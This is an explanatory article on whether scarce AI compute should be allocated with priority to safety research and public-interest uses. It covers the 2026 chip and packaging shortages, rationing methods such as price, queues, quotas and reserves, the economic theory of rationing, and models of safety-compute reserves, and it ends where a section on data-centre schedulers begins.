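# Priority access to scarce compute for safety research and public-interest uses

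## What is scarce and who decides today

Priority access to compute means serving some users ahead of others for a reason other than what they pay. Compute is the capacity used to train, run and test AI models, whether counted as chips, time on chips or usage of a finished model. Demand for compute has exceeded supply for several years, and some people have proposed giving priority to certain uses, usually safety research (work meant to make AI systems reliable and controllable rather than more capable) and evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Others would add medical or climate research, or the needs of allied countries. Governments gave similar priority to some uses of steel and copper in wartime, and in the United States the Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets the government put its own orders first.

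No government openly runs a priority-access system for AI compute in general. Chips and computing time mostly go to buyers who signed large contracts early, and a few companies divide the rest among their customers. How much this matters depends on what is scarce, which changed during the autumn of 2026.

### The parts of compute

An accelerator is a chip suited to the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the US company Nvidia sells most of those. Providers usually sell or grant computing time in accelerator-hours (one accelerator running for one hour).

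Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply stacks of very fast memory. A packaging step, which TSMC sells under the name CoWoS, then joins processor and memory side by side so that data can move between them quickly enough. Each finished accelerator needs all three, so the scarcest one limits how many can be made.

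In late 2026 the scarce input was memory, at least by Nvidia's account. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the company's August earnings call, Nvidia named memory as its biggest constraint and its finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions". Kress said customers' forecasts would support a doubling of revenue in the following year, but Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because its suppliers could not keep up. On analysts' average revenue estimate of $411 billion for the current year, that gap is about $123 billion of equipment that customers say they want and Nvidia cannot deliver. The figure may be too high because it rests on buyers' own forecasts, and buyers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. The delays are easier to check, and Nvidia's resellers told Martin of lead times as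 long as a year.

Packaging is also scarce. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) covered chief executive C.C. Wei's remarks on the subject during TSMC's July earnings call. Two months later, packaging and TSMC's most advanced production lines were still short of capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives an estimate of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028, while *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 in 2027. But the machines for this work take seven to nine months to arrive, so an emergency order placed today would add nothing until well into next year. In October TSMC was reportedly weighing a 20% price rise for packaging, according to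 Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which suggests the company doesn't expect a surplus.

Electricity is a slower constraint on compute. An Nvidia H200, an older-generation accelerator, draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 50,000 needs up to 35 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. That is roughly the average use of 30,000 American homes, and a new grid connection of that size can take years. The constraint mainly affects where and when new data centres open.

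Most users rent computing capacity in the cloud instead of buying chips. They rent it from Amazon, Microsoft and Google or from "neoclouds", younger firms such as CoreWeave that specialise in accelerators. All three big providers were short of capacity at the end of October, according to the blogger Sean (2026) in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*. Many users rent no machines and instead pay an AI company for answers from its model. For them, compute takes the form of model usage, which providers count in tokens (fragments of words). An outside evaluator who wants to test a closed model also depends on access to the model itself. Spare GPUs would not help, because the model runs only on machines that its developer controls or rents.

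### The worry about a glut in 2027

By the last week of November, investors had begun talking about a surplus of compute instead of a shortage. Sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

The most specific evidence concerns SpaceX, which owns large AI data centres and rents out part of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an accelerator-hour to $10–12. Parekh (2026) collected this and several related signs in *AI*, an issue of his industry newsletter. Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, which SpaceX is offering to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, against a going rate of $6.53. Ornn, which keeps an index of actual rental deals, recorded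 that prices for two Blackwell models had fallen from their recent peaks, by 24% for the B300 and about 9% for the B200. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports, citing brokers, that some start-ups are trying to pass on rented capacity they do not need.

More supply is due. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. New US rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres may also lead to hardware returning to American renters.

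Musk disputes this reading. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he wrote that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, and that SpaceX's average price was rising. Musk has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out GPUs, but the split he describes is plausible. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and idle servers scattered across different buildings can't replace them.

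The two stories are more compatible than they first seem, because rents respond within days, while memory and packaging capacity take most of a year to change. Parekh's figures also show B200 rents up 48% since late August. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that the company expected revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, up from $115.8 billion in the one just ended. A general glut in 2027 is possible, but the evidence so far shows only a few weeks of falling rents from a very high level. Rents have fallen for new chips as well as old ones, and the B300's fell 24%, more than the 16% that Ornn recorded for the older H200.

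Part of the shortage may never have been physical. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, retells a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia, months before November, faced an "avalanche" of incoming wafers and memory while its prices were driving even large cloud companies to look elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the August earnings call, and it has led to speculation that Nvidia kept prices up when it could have cut them. The reporting supports the buildup of supplies and the financing deals that followed, but it does not establish the motive.

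In the SpaceX case, before the cut, a small renter paid upwards of $15 for an hour that Anthropic and Google were getting for $10 to $12, a premium of 25% to 55%. University groups and safety non-profits are small renters, so the shortage cost them more per hour than it cost the richest companies. The first sign that the shortage was easing was the disappearance of that premium. A scheme that gave such groups first claim on H200 hours might be unnecessary in 2027, but the same scheme might still be needed for large clusters of new chips or for usage of the strongest models.

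### Five ways to divide a short supply

Suppose a cloud provider has 100 accelerators free next week and three customers who want 160 in total. A chatbot company wants 90 and would pay up to $12 an hour for each. A drug company wants 40 and would pay up to $9. A grant-funded safety lab wants 30 and can pay $6.

Under *price rationing*, the provider raises the price until demand fits supply. At $9, the chatbot company takes its 90, the drug company takes the remaining ten, and the lab gets nothing. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to judge whose work is worth more. But the result depends on what each customer can spend as well as on what the work is worth.

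In a *queue*, the provider holds the price at, say, $6 and serves requests in the order they arrive. If the drug company asked first, then the lab, then the chatbot company, they get 40, 30 and 30, and the chatbot company waits for the other 60 it requested. Customers soon learn to ask early and for more than they need.

A *priority rating* is a mark on an order that obliges the supplier to fill it before lower-rated and unrated ones. If the lab's order carries a rating, the lab gets its 30 machines regardless of when it asked. The chatbot company still wants 90, but only 70 remain, so their price climbs to $12 and the drug company drops out. Economists and administrators call such losses *displacement*, and here they fall partly on a customer whose work many people would also consider to be in the public interest. If the drug company and then the chatbot company also obtain ratings, the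 rated orders add up to 160 machines when only 100 are available, and a rating no longer determines whose order is filled first, a problem known as *priority inflation*.

A *quota* is a fixed quantity for a named user or programme over a set period. For example, an authority might assign 50 machines to one user and 25 each to two others, one of them a lab. Each user can plan around a known amount, but if the lab's experiment fails, its 25 machines sit idle unless the rules let it pass them to another user. When there are too many users to deal with individually, the authority can give the quota to a *claimant*, a body that states the needs of a group and divides what it receives among the members.

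A *reserved share* keeps part of total capacity for a class of use. If the provider reserves 20 of its 100 machines for safety research, the lab gets all 20, though it would have to split them with a second lab if one needed machines too. The other 80 are allocated by price, and the chatbot company gets them all. In a week without safety work, the provider can leave the 20 idle or lend them out. Lending works only if the provider can take them back by *preemption*, which means stopping a running job so a more important one can use the machine.

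| Method | Chatbot company (wants 90) | Drug company (wants 40) | Safety lab (wants 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Queue | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Rating for the lab, price for the rest | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Quota | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Reserved share of 20, price for the rest | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Real systems mix these methods. A cloud company can sell most of the machines in a building on long contracts at a negotiated price, reserve some for its own researchers, and run a queue for the rest.

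### What safety and public-interest work needs

Safety researchers run a model many thousands of times while recording its internal activity, to work out how it arrives at its answers. They deliberately train models to misbehave, then check whether their detection methods catch the misbehavior. They also retrain models with altered data or objectives and compare the results, which takes the most compute because each comparison requires another training run. Evaluators use less compute for training and more for running models. When they test whether a model can break into a computer network, each attempt may take the model hours, and they repeat the test because one attempt proves little. Other public-interest users mostly do ordinary scientific work, on subjects such as protein structure, weather and materials. Since 2026, they have also included hospitals, utilities and software maintainers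 who want a strong model to find holes in their systems before an attacker does.

At the late-November market rent of $6.53 an hour for an H200, a researcher who uses eight accelerators for a week spends about $9,000. A team that runs 100 continuously for a month uses 72,000 accelerator-hours and spends about $470,000. Running 1,000 for three months, which would be a very large project for anyone outside an AI company, takes 2.2 million accelerator-hours and costs about $14 million.

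Commercial use is far larger. Anthropic has been paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for one data centre, Colossus 1, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The cluster of 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up provides 36 million accelerator-hours a month, 500 times what the 100-accelerator team uses. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data-centre products in one quarter. Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure of every kind in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research data reported in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

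A hundred of those very large projects running at once would cost $1.4 billion a quarter, under 1% of cloud spending. The comparison is rough, because much of that spending has nothing to do with AI, and because safety work inside AI companies may need far more compute than outsiders could use. Still, serving all the outside safety research anyone has plausibly proposed would displace little commercial work, which makes priority easier to justify. But a government or a foundation could also afford to buy that compute, in which case the argument for priority has to rest on speed, access to particular clusters, or access to models that are not for sale, rather than on money.

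### Who decides now

Long-term contracts largely decide who gets compute before a shortage appears. Developers signed long, expensive rental agreements during the boom to make sure they got chips, and they still pay for the servers when training pauses (Faisal, 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). A research group that depends on one grant after another cannot sign a three-year contract, so it has to rent whatever capacity is left. Some contracts are easier to end. SpaceX's leases let either side leave with 90 days' notice, which is why 50,000 accelerators could return to the market so quickly.

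Nvidia supplies the cloud companies with chips, and in a shortage it has to choose among its customers. It publishes no formula for doing so. *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, by Phoebe and Qianer, reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always kept a close eye on how chips are "doled out" among cloud customers. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the same article, adds that Huang has to keep a set of cloud companies loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD's or Google's chips. If so, Nvidia will favour customers who might otherwise switch to a rival, and a safety non-profit has no order it could threaten to place elsewhere.

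Nvidia has a hold on both its suppliers and its customers. Nvidia and Apple are the dominant customers for TSMC's advanced production and packaging, though Chen found that Amazon's chip unit had recently won a larger share. Nvidia also uses its financial strength to back buyers it wants to keep. Tom's Hardware puts its financial guarantees at $530 billion (*Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*). Countries without a leading chip company of their own get what is left, and Europe buys on the open market, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year*.

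How soon a buyer gets servers also depends partly on luck and on how much stock the maker holds. One reseller told Martin that Dell and other makers were quoting 12 to 16 weeks for a server, while Supermicro, which had taken a risk by building up inventory, could ship certain models in about two weeks.

The AI companies that sell model usage make the last set of decisions. They cap how many requests or tokens a customer can send in a minute, a day or a week, and the caps commonly rise with the customer's past spending. They also decide who can use a model at all. The caps limit how much testing an independent evaluator can do, regardless of the supply of chips, and the company that sets them also sells the model the evaluator wants to test.

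### Two governments steer without a system

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that China's shortage of AI chips was so severe that the authorities were rationing the output of SMIC, the country's leading contract chip maker, and directing it to Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip designer. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* summarises the report. Beijing had reportedly already ordered state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips, which increased demand for a small supply. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official who worked on export controls, told the Journal that even five times China's estimated production would not meet domestic need.

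The companies themselves have disclosed much less. SMIC reported a utilisation rate of 92.5% for the second quarter of 2025, up 2.9 percentage points from the previous quarter, and its smaller rival Hua Hong reported 109.5% for the third. Both figures are consistent with a shortage, but they don't show who got the advanced chips, because they are company-wide rates and both companies make large volumes of older, simpler chips. TrendForce cites no published order, quota figure or statement from SMIC, Huawei or the government. If its report is right, one company got priority because of its national importance, and smaller designers lost out. MetaX, a Shanghai start-up, was linking several smaller chips made with older technology to do the same work, which used a lot more electricity. Outsiders can't tell whether MetaX did so because officials had moved it back in the queue or because SMIC had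 little to sell anyone.

The American case concerns access to a model. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, and judged it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, including operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency (NSA), and planned to add about 70 more. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the expansion. Bloomberg then confirmed the objection with an anonymous administration official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

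Officials objected partly because they feared misuse. A group of unauthorised users had already got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among those who believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to deliver.

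"Compute is not a constraint", an Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more users. The objection about compute rests on unnamed sources. Reports also differ on how strong the objection was. The Decoder wrote that the White House had "rejected" the plan, while The Next Web wrote that the White House "opposes" it. Neither names a legal power that officials could have used to stop the company. Figures for Anthropic's capacity and for the compute a Mythos user consumes would settle the disagreement, but neither side published them.

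Later events also leave open whether compute for Mythos was really short in April. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that it wanted much more capacity that spring, and its return of the H200s shows that it had a surplus of older chips by November. The weeks of argument also took place during a wider dispute, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out over military uses of its models. Officials may therefore have had reasons for caution that had nothing to do with chips.

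If the compute argument was sincere, the White House was in effect asking for a priority rating that put the NSA's use of Mythos ahead of some 70 companies. The Next Web describes them as civilian companies that Anthropic had already approved, and they would presumably have used the model to look for weaknesses in their own software. They had no published rule to consult and no office to appeal to.

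## When priority does better than price

The usual economic remedy for a shortage is to let the price rise. Each customer then decides whether an hour of compute is worth the price, which it can judge better than an official could. Customers whose jobs can wait have a reason to wait, and the provider has a reason to add machines. A system that gives a safety lab priority loses some of these benefits.

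Price can still send compute to the wrong users, for two reasons. First, a buyer's bid leaves out benefits to other people. If a lab finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, many people outside the lab benefit, but the lab can't charge them for it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that markets undervalue such public goods and suggest subsidised compute as one correction. Second, a bid depends on the buyer's wealth. A lab that could do $50 worth of useful work in an hour of compute but has only $6 to spend can bid only $6.

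Most of the formal economics of rationing concerns wealth, while the case for giving safety research priority rests mainly on its benefits to others. Advocates of priority access sometimes cite the work on wealth to support this case, but it applies less well than one might hope.

### Rationing as a remedy for unequal wealth

The classic treatment comes from the economist Martin Weitzman. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compares two ways of dividing a fixed supply among people whom the authorities can't tell apart. One is to give everyone the same ration, and the other is to sell at the price that clears the market. Each person's demand is

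x = A − Bλp + ε

where p is the price, ε is the person's need relative to the average, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to that person, which is more for the poor. A and B are the same for everyone, λ averages one, ε averages zero, and need is unrelated to wealth. The ideal division gives each person the average share plus ε, which is what people would buy if they all had the same income.

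Weitzman scores each method by its average squared distance from that ideal. Equal rations don't vary with need, so their error is V(ε), the variance of need. Selling allocates by wealth as well as need, and its error is B²p²V(λ). Rationing therefore does better than selling when V(ε) is smaller than B²p²V(λ).

Suppose the average share is 50 accelerator-hours, and half the labs need ten hours more than that while half need ten fewer. Within each half, equal numbers of labs are rich (λ = 0.5) and poor (λ = 1.5), so V(ε) is 100 and V(λ) is 0.25. If Bp is 10, wealth shifts each lab's purchase by five hours. A poor lab with high need then buys 55 hours when it should have 60. The squared error from selling is 25, compared with 100 for equal rations, so selling does better. If a shortage triples the price, Bp rises to 30 and wealth shifts purchases by 15 hours. The poor lab with high need now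 buys 45 hours, while a rich lab with low need buys 55. The error from selling rises to 225, so equal rations of 50 hours do better.

The case for rationing over pricing is stronger when needs are similar and wealth is very unequal, and high prices make that inequality matter more. In a compute shortage, wealth is very unequal and prices are high, but needs differ widely. One safety project may use eight accelerators for a week and another 1,000 for three months. Equal rations might suit a class of doctoral students, but they would serve the field poorly.

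Weitzman also treats fair distribution of the good as an end in itself, as many people do for basic food or medical care. That assumption is harder to defend for compute, which is a means to other things. He leaves out where the sales revenue goes, which he warns may matter more than anything else in the comparison.

Later work takes revenue into account. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, study buyers and sellers who privately know both how much they value a good and how much they value money. A planner picks the trading rules that maximise total utility, provided nobody has to trade and nobody gains by lying. Price controls with rationing can be best when inequality among buyers or among sellers is large and their behaviour in the market reveals who is poor.

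The 2018 draft of *Redistribution through Markets* shows that one price for buyers and one for sellers is enough when inequality on each side is modest. When sellers differ greatly in wealth, the planner may set the sellers' price above the market level and choose among the larger number who want to sell. The people willing to sell tend to be those who need money most, so the higher price reaches them. This is part of the reason for the price floor in Iran's legal market for kidneys.

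By contrast, rationing is never optimal for buyers under the draft's conditions, however unequal the buyers are. A cash payment reaches everyone, while a discount helps only those who buy, and the poorest mostly don't. The exception is when the planner can't make flat payments to a whole group, because rationing is then nearly the only way to help buyers. Safety labs are buyers, so this result is an argument against giving them priority wherever someone can give them money instead.

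Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, come closer to the compute problem because they model a single authority allocating a fixed supply. The authority can see a label for each recipient, such as an income bracket, but not how much the recipient deserves help. Two situations favour prices below the market level. In one, the labelled group deserves help on average, every member wants the good, and the authority can't pay the group in cash. In the other, willingness to pay within the group mostly reflects wealth, so a low bid is a sign of need. If the authority can pay the group in cash, it should never give the good free to every member. When the recipients are corporations, Akbarpour and colleagues expect selling to do better, because the revenue can do more good elsewhere.

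Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* that governments should address inequality through taxes and leave goods markets alone only under strict conditions, roughly that people's tastes for the good carry no information about who deserves help. In healthcare, tastes do carry some information. The tax system can't identify poor people who use little care relative to their need, but a subsidy for basic care reaches them. A counterpart for compute is hard to find, because a funder that reads a lab's research plan and accounts already knows far more than the lab's bid would reveal.

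So the wealth argument gives fairly weak support to priority for safety labs. It gives good support to funding them.

### A reserve and a grant with the same result

The argument from benefits to others applies even when no one is poor. If a fixed supply of 1,000 units of compute is all in commercial use, and commercial demand is P = 10 − 0.008Q, the price is 2. If an authority then reserves 50 units for safety research, commercial users are left with 950, and the price rises to 2.4. The uses that drop out were worth between 2 and 2.4 a unit, or 2.2 on average, so commercial users lose 110 in value. The reserve is worthwhile if safety use is worth more than 2.2 a unit to society as a whole, whatever the lab could have bid.

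A cash grant can produce the same allocation of compute as priority access. If the safety lab receives a grant of 120, it can buy 50 units at 2.4 each. Commercial users again end up with 950 units, and the same uses drop out, but a different party pays.

| Gain or loss | Free reserve of 50 units | Cash grant of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial users | −390 | −390 |
| Sellers of compute | +280 | +400 |
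| Taxpayers | 0 | −120 |
| Total, before counting the safety work | −110 | −110 |

Commercial users lose 390 under either a grant or a reserve, mostly because they pay 0.4 more for each of the 950 units they keep. A grant therefore displaces them as much as a reserve does, though this is easy to overlook because no official takes compute from anyone. Sellers gain even when they give the reserved units away, since the higher price on the other 950 more than covers the lost revenue. This depends on demand responding weakly to price, as it does here. The grant moves a further 120 from taxpayers to sellers.

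The loss of 110 also depends on price deciding which commercial users leave. If an official instead bumps 50 units of commercial work without regard to its value, the expected loss is 300, because the average unit in use is worth 6. Safety work would then have to be worth 6 a unit to justify the loss. A reserve that lets price allocate the remaining compute therefore loses much less value than an order that stops jobs arbitrarily.

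On these numbers, a government with the money has little reason to prefer the reserve. Cash is also more flexible, since a lab with 120 to spend can rent a different chip, hire an engineer, or wait for rents to fall. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many economists prefer cash to in-kind help for reasons like these. Any justification for priority therefore has to come from a market that differs from the one in the example.

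### When money is not enough

Long leases can leave little compute for anyone else to buy. If they cover 980 of the 1,000 units, a lab with a grant can buy at most 20 unless a leaseholder sublets. This is a realistic worry. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an Anthropic filing in which the company reports procuring most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the machines. But leaseholders do sublet when the price is high enough, as start-ups with spare servers were trying to do in November. Priority helps most where leases forbid subletting, or where a project needs one large connected cluster and every such cluster is full.

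Sellers can also choose their customers. Nvidia divides its scarce chips among cloud companies partly to keep them loyal, and AI developers decide who may use their strongest models. A larger budget may not help a lab that a seller refuses to serve. The lab needs someone to require the seller to serve it, or at least to persuade the seller.

Price controls produce a similar result. If the provider holds the price at 2, commercial users still want all 1,000 units, and the lab's 50 bring total demand to 1,050. The lab can't outbid anyone, so who gets the units depends on who arrives first or whom the provider favours. AI companies that cap usage instead of raising prices create a mild version of this problem. Letting the price rise would make a grant work again.

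Urgency is the remaining reason, and it has a formal basis of its own. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman considers an authority that wants a certain amount of something from producers whose costs it doesn't know exactly. It can name a price and let them respond, or order a quantity. He finds that the advantage of naming a price is approximately

σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

where σ² measures the uncertainty about marginal cost, C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises, and B″ is how marginal benefit changes with quantity (a negative number, because extra units are worth less and less). If marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises, the expression is negative and the authority should order the quantity. Weitzman's example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft flights. Ordering airlines to provide them is wasteful, since some will have much higher costs than others,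 but naming a price and getting too few planes would be a disaster.

The compute example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose a government offers providers 2.4 per unit supplied to safety work, expecting to get 50 units. If commercial demand is slightly stronger than expected, at P = 10.4 − 0.008Q, providers can sell all 1,000 units to commercial users at 2.4, and safety labs may get none. If demand is slightly weaker, at P = 9.6 − 0.008Q, safety labs get 100. An evaluation that needs 50 units before a model's release date would fail in the first case and would not need the extra 50 in the second, so the order, or the reserve, is clearly better here.

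The fixed price is better for a programme of many small projects of roughly equal value. It gives the labs more compute when commercial users have little need for it and less when those users need it badly. Weitzman also finds that the advantage of prices grows with the number of independent producers, because those with the lowest costs can then supply the most.

Weitzman also observes that companies almost never divide resources among their own departments by price. Ford and General Motors ran small trials of internal prices in the early 1960s and went back to planning. An AI company that assigns machines to its own teams by decision instead of by auction is doing what nearly every large firm does.

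Money still matters despite these four obstacles. A priority order commonly moves the buyer to the front of the line without lowering the price. When Sastry and colleagues discuss a government reserve of AI chips, they imagine the government paying fair market value and perhaps using the Defense Production Act to have its orders served first. A safety lab in a real shortage might need both a grant and a place in line.

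### When supply can grow

Supply can reasonably be treated as fixed during the months it takes new packaging machines to arrive. The cost of extra output rises so steeply over that period that, under Weitzman's 1974 formula, setting a price and ordering a quantity are nearly equivalent. Either method can determine who gets the existing machines, but neither changes total supply much.

Over a longer period, providers can add capacity as the price rises. If they add one unit for every 0.008 increase above 2, a grant that buys 50 units raises the price only to 2.2. Providers build 25 of those units, and commercial users give up the other 25. If providers could add any amount at a cost of 2 a unit, a grant of 100 would buy 50 new units without displacing any commercial users.

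A reserve does worse here, at least if it is free and permanent. If each unit of capacity costs 2 to build, a provider that must give away 5% of what it builds has to charge about 2.11 a unit for the rest to break even. This works as a tax on new capacity. Sastry and colleagues make the related point that capping chip production would raise prices and discourage investment in factories that people may later want.

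Whether high prices are fair also depends partly on how much supply can grow. *Price gouging* (2025) finds reason for concern when supply and demand respond little to price and the good is critical, as with hand sanitiser in a pandemic. High prices then strain poor buyers and give sellers a windfall without increasing supply much. This concern mostly disappears once the market settles and prices are close to costs. Interfluidity's blog post *Price rationing* (2023) adds that concentrated industries tend to respond to a surge in demand by raising prices rather than producing more, as competitive industries would. The accelerator industry is extremely concentrated, so its supply may stay unresponsive to price for longer than in most industries. Even so, the argument supports priority only as a temporary measure, and it weakens with every large delivery of chips.

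### Using compute to steer AI progress

So far the aim has been to get safety labs the compute their work justifies, but Sastry and colleagues argue that whoever allocates compute can also influence which AI systems people build, and when. Chips are easier to withhold than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, only a few companies make them, and a chip in use by one project isn't available to another.

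Sastry and colleagues draw mainly on the idea of *differential technological development*, which means trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. A government could direct compute to safety methods, cyberdefence or defences against biological attack. The order matters because chips and algorithms keep improving. An ability that only a giant cluster can produce today will eventually require only much smaller machines that nobody can practically oversee, and the defences should exist by then. Sastry and colleagues also discuss sharing compute with poorer countries, slowing or speeding up the whole field, and setting up a joint international project. They don't all agree on which of these would be wise, and they call allocation "a blunt tool" because it depends on knowing in advance whose work will do good.

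This argument does not fully fit the small reserve in the example. Moving 50 units to safety speeds up safety work, but it slows dangerous work only if the units come from those doing it. When price decides who loses out, those units come from the users who valued compute least, probably start-ups, universities or customers with marginal uses. The companies that train the strongest models can pay 2.4 as easily as 2. A reserve of that kind therefore changes the balance between safety and capabilities mainly by adding safety work.

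Gan asks who within a single AI company should give up compute when a regulator wants more of it for safety. His model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At the start, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Taking compute from customers means they lose service now. Taking it from capability research delays stronger models, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger. But the delay also prolongs the company's exposure to the risks of the models it already has, and customers have to wait longer for the research machines to be freed up to serve them.

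Which source is better depends on that last effect. If customers can use all the machines that research eventually releases, each unit of lost service reduces risk by 0.084 when customers give up the compute and by 0.062 when research does. If customers can use none of those machines, the figure for research rises to 0.111. On Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of the company's compute spending goes to things other than paying customers. In his model, that share is more than enough for taking compute from research to cause less lost service for the same risk reduction in either case.

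In Gan's main result, taking the compute from customers and using most of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk, while customers lose 11.5% of their service over the period. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose or fitted most of the other numbers. The results help show which assumptions matter but are much less useful as a forecast of what a reserve would achieve.

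### Safety work that also makes models stronger

Some research meant to make models safer also makes them more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. *Safetywashing* (2024) finds that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company can therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. If a priority scheme rewarded such scores, it would give compute to capabilities work labelled as safety research.

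In the reserve example, suppose a unit of safety compute produces results worth 3 but also does harm worth 1 by speeding up dangerous capabilities. Its net value is 2, which is less than the 2.2 it displaces. But if the displaced use would also have done harm worth 1, its net value was only 1.2, and the reserve is still worthwhile. The objection is therefore serious when safety research displaces a payroll company's chatbot, but much weaker when it displaces the training of a stronger model.

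*Safetywashing* suggests choosing problems whose solutions improve safety independently of scale, and reporting how closely each new measure of safety tracks general ability. This would help officials decide which projects count as safety research. Some safety work will still advance capabilities, and Gan finds that this overlap matters more than the other uncertainties he tests. In his model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, except when safety work also advances capabilities.

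*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that safety research needs time as well as machines. Researchers increasingly use AI systems to help with safety work, and if capabilities advance twice as fast, they have half as long to use each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety and into capabilities. A reserve would partly offset that shift, but it wouldn't slow the arrival of new models.

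### Whether compute is the bottleneck

A lab can only use as much compute as its people know what to do with. Suppose the lab with 50 reserved units has researchers for just 30. Commercial users still lose 110, or about 3.7 for each unit the lab uses, instead of 2.2. Sastry and colleagues accept the general point in one sentence, citing Musser and colleagues on the need for skilled people, but don't pursue it. Gan's assumptions also limit how much dedicated compute helps. Half of the safety learning in his model needs none, and doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth.

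One reply is that compute increasingly substitutes for labour. AI systems can write code and run experiments if they have accelerators to run on, so a small team with plenty of compute can attempt more than it could have two years ago. This only weakens the objection, because people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. Another reply is that skilled people go where they can get compute. A researcher who can't run large experiments at a university has a reason to join an AI company, but might stay if they had a dependable supply of compute.

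A funder could test whether labs are shorter of talent or compute by offering each one a choice between 50 units of compute and the 120 units of money it would cost. Labs that took the money and hired people would show that talent was their tighter limit. Labs that took the compute would show either that they were short of machines or that they couldn't buy any with the money.

Some work is limited more by access to models than by compute or money. Spare accelerators are no use to an outside evaluator of a closed model, and money doesn't help if the developer refuses or caps the account. Researchers who study a model's internal activity need more access than ordinary customers, who see only its answers. Those who work on openly released models don't have this problem, but most of the strongest models are closed.

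Compute includes model usage, so this is partly an objection to giving priority for the wrong kind of compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest subsidised capacity for defensive uses of models, and the same idea could apply to outside testing. The developer would set aside some usage for evaluators, lift the ordinary caps for them, and grant whatever deeper access the test requires. This would take few machines, but the developer would also have to give up some control over who examines its model, which may be why it hasn't already offered the capacity.

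## How one job is put ahead of another in a data centre

Priority takes effect through a scheduler, the program that decides which waiting job starts next on a shared group of machines (a cluster). If a company promises its safety team 5% of its compute, or a government orders a provider to serve a lab first, an engineer has to turn the promise or order into scheduler settings. These settings determine how long the team or lab waits and how much work other users lose.

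### From submission to start

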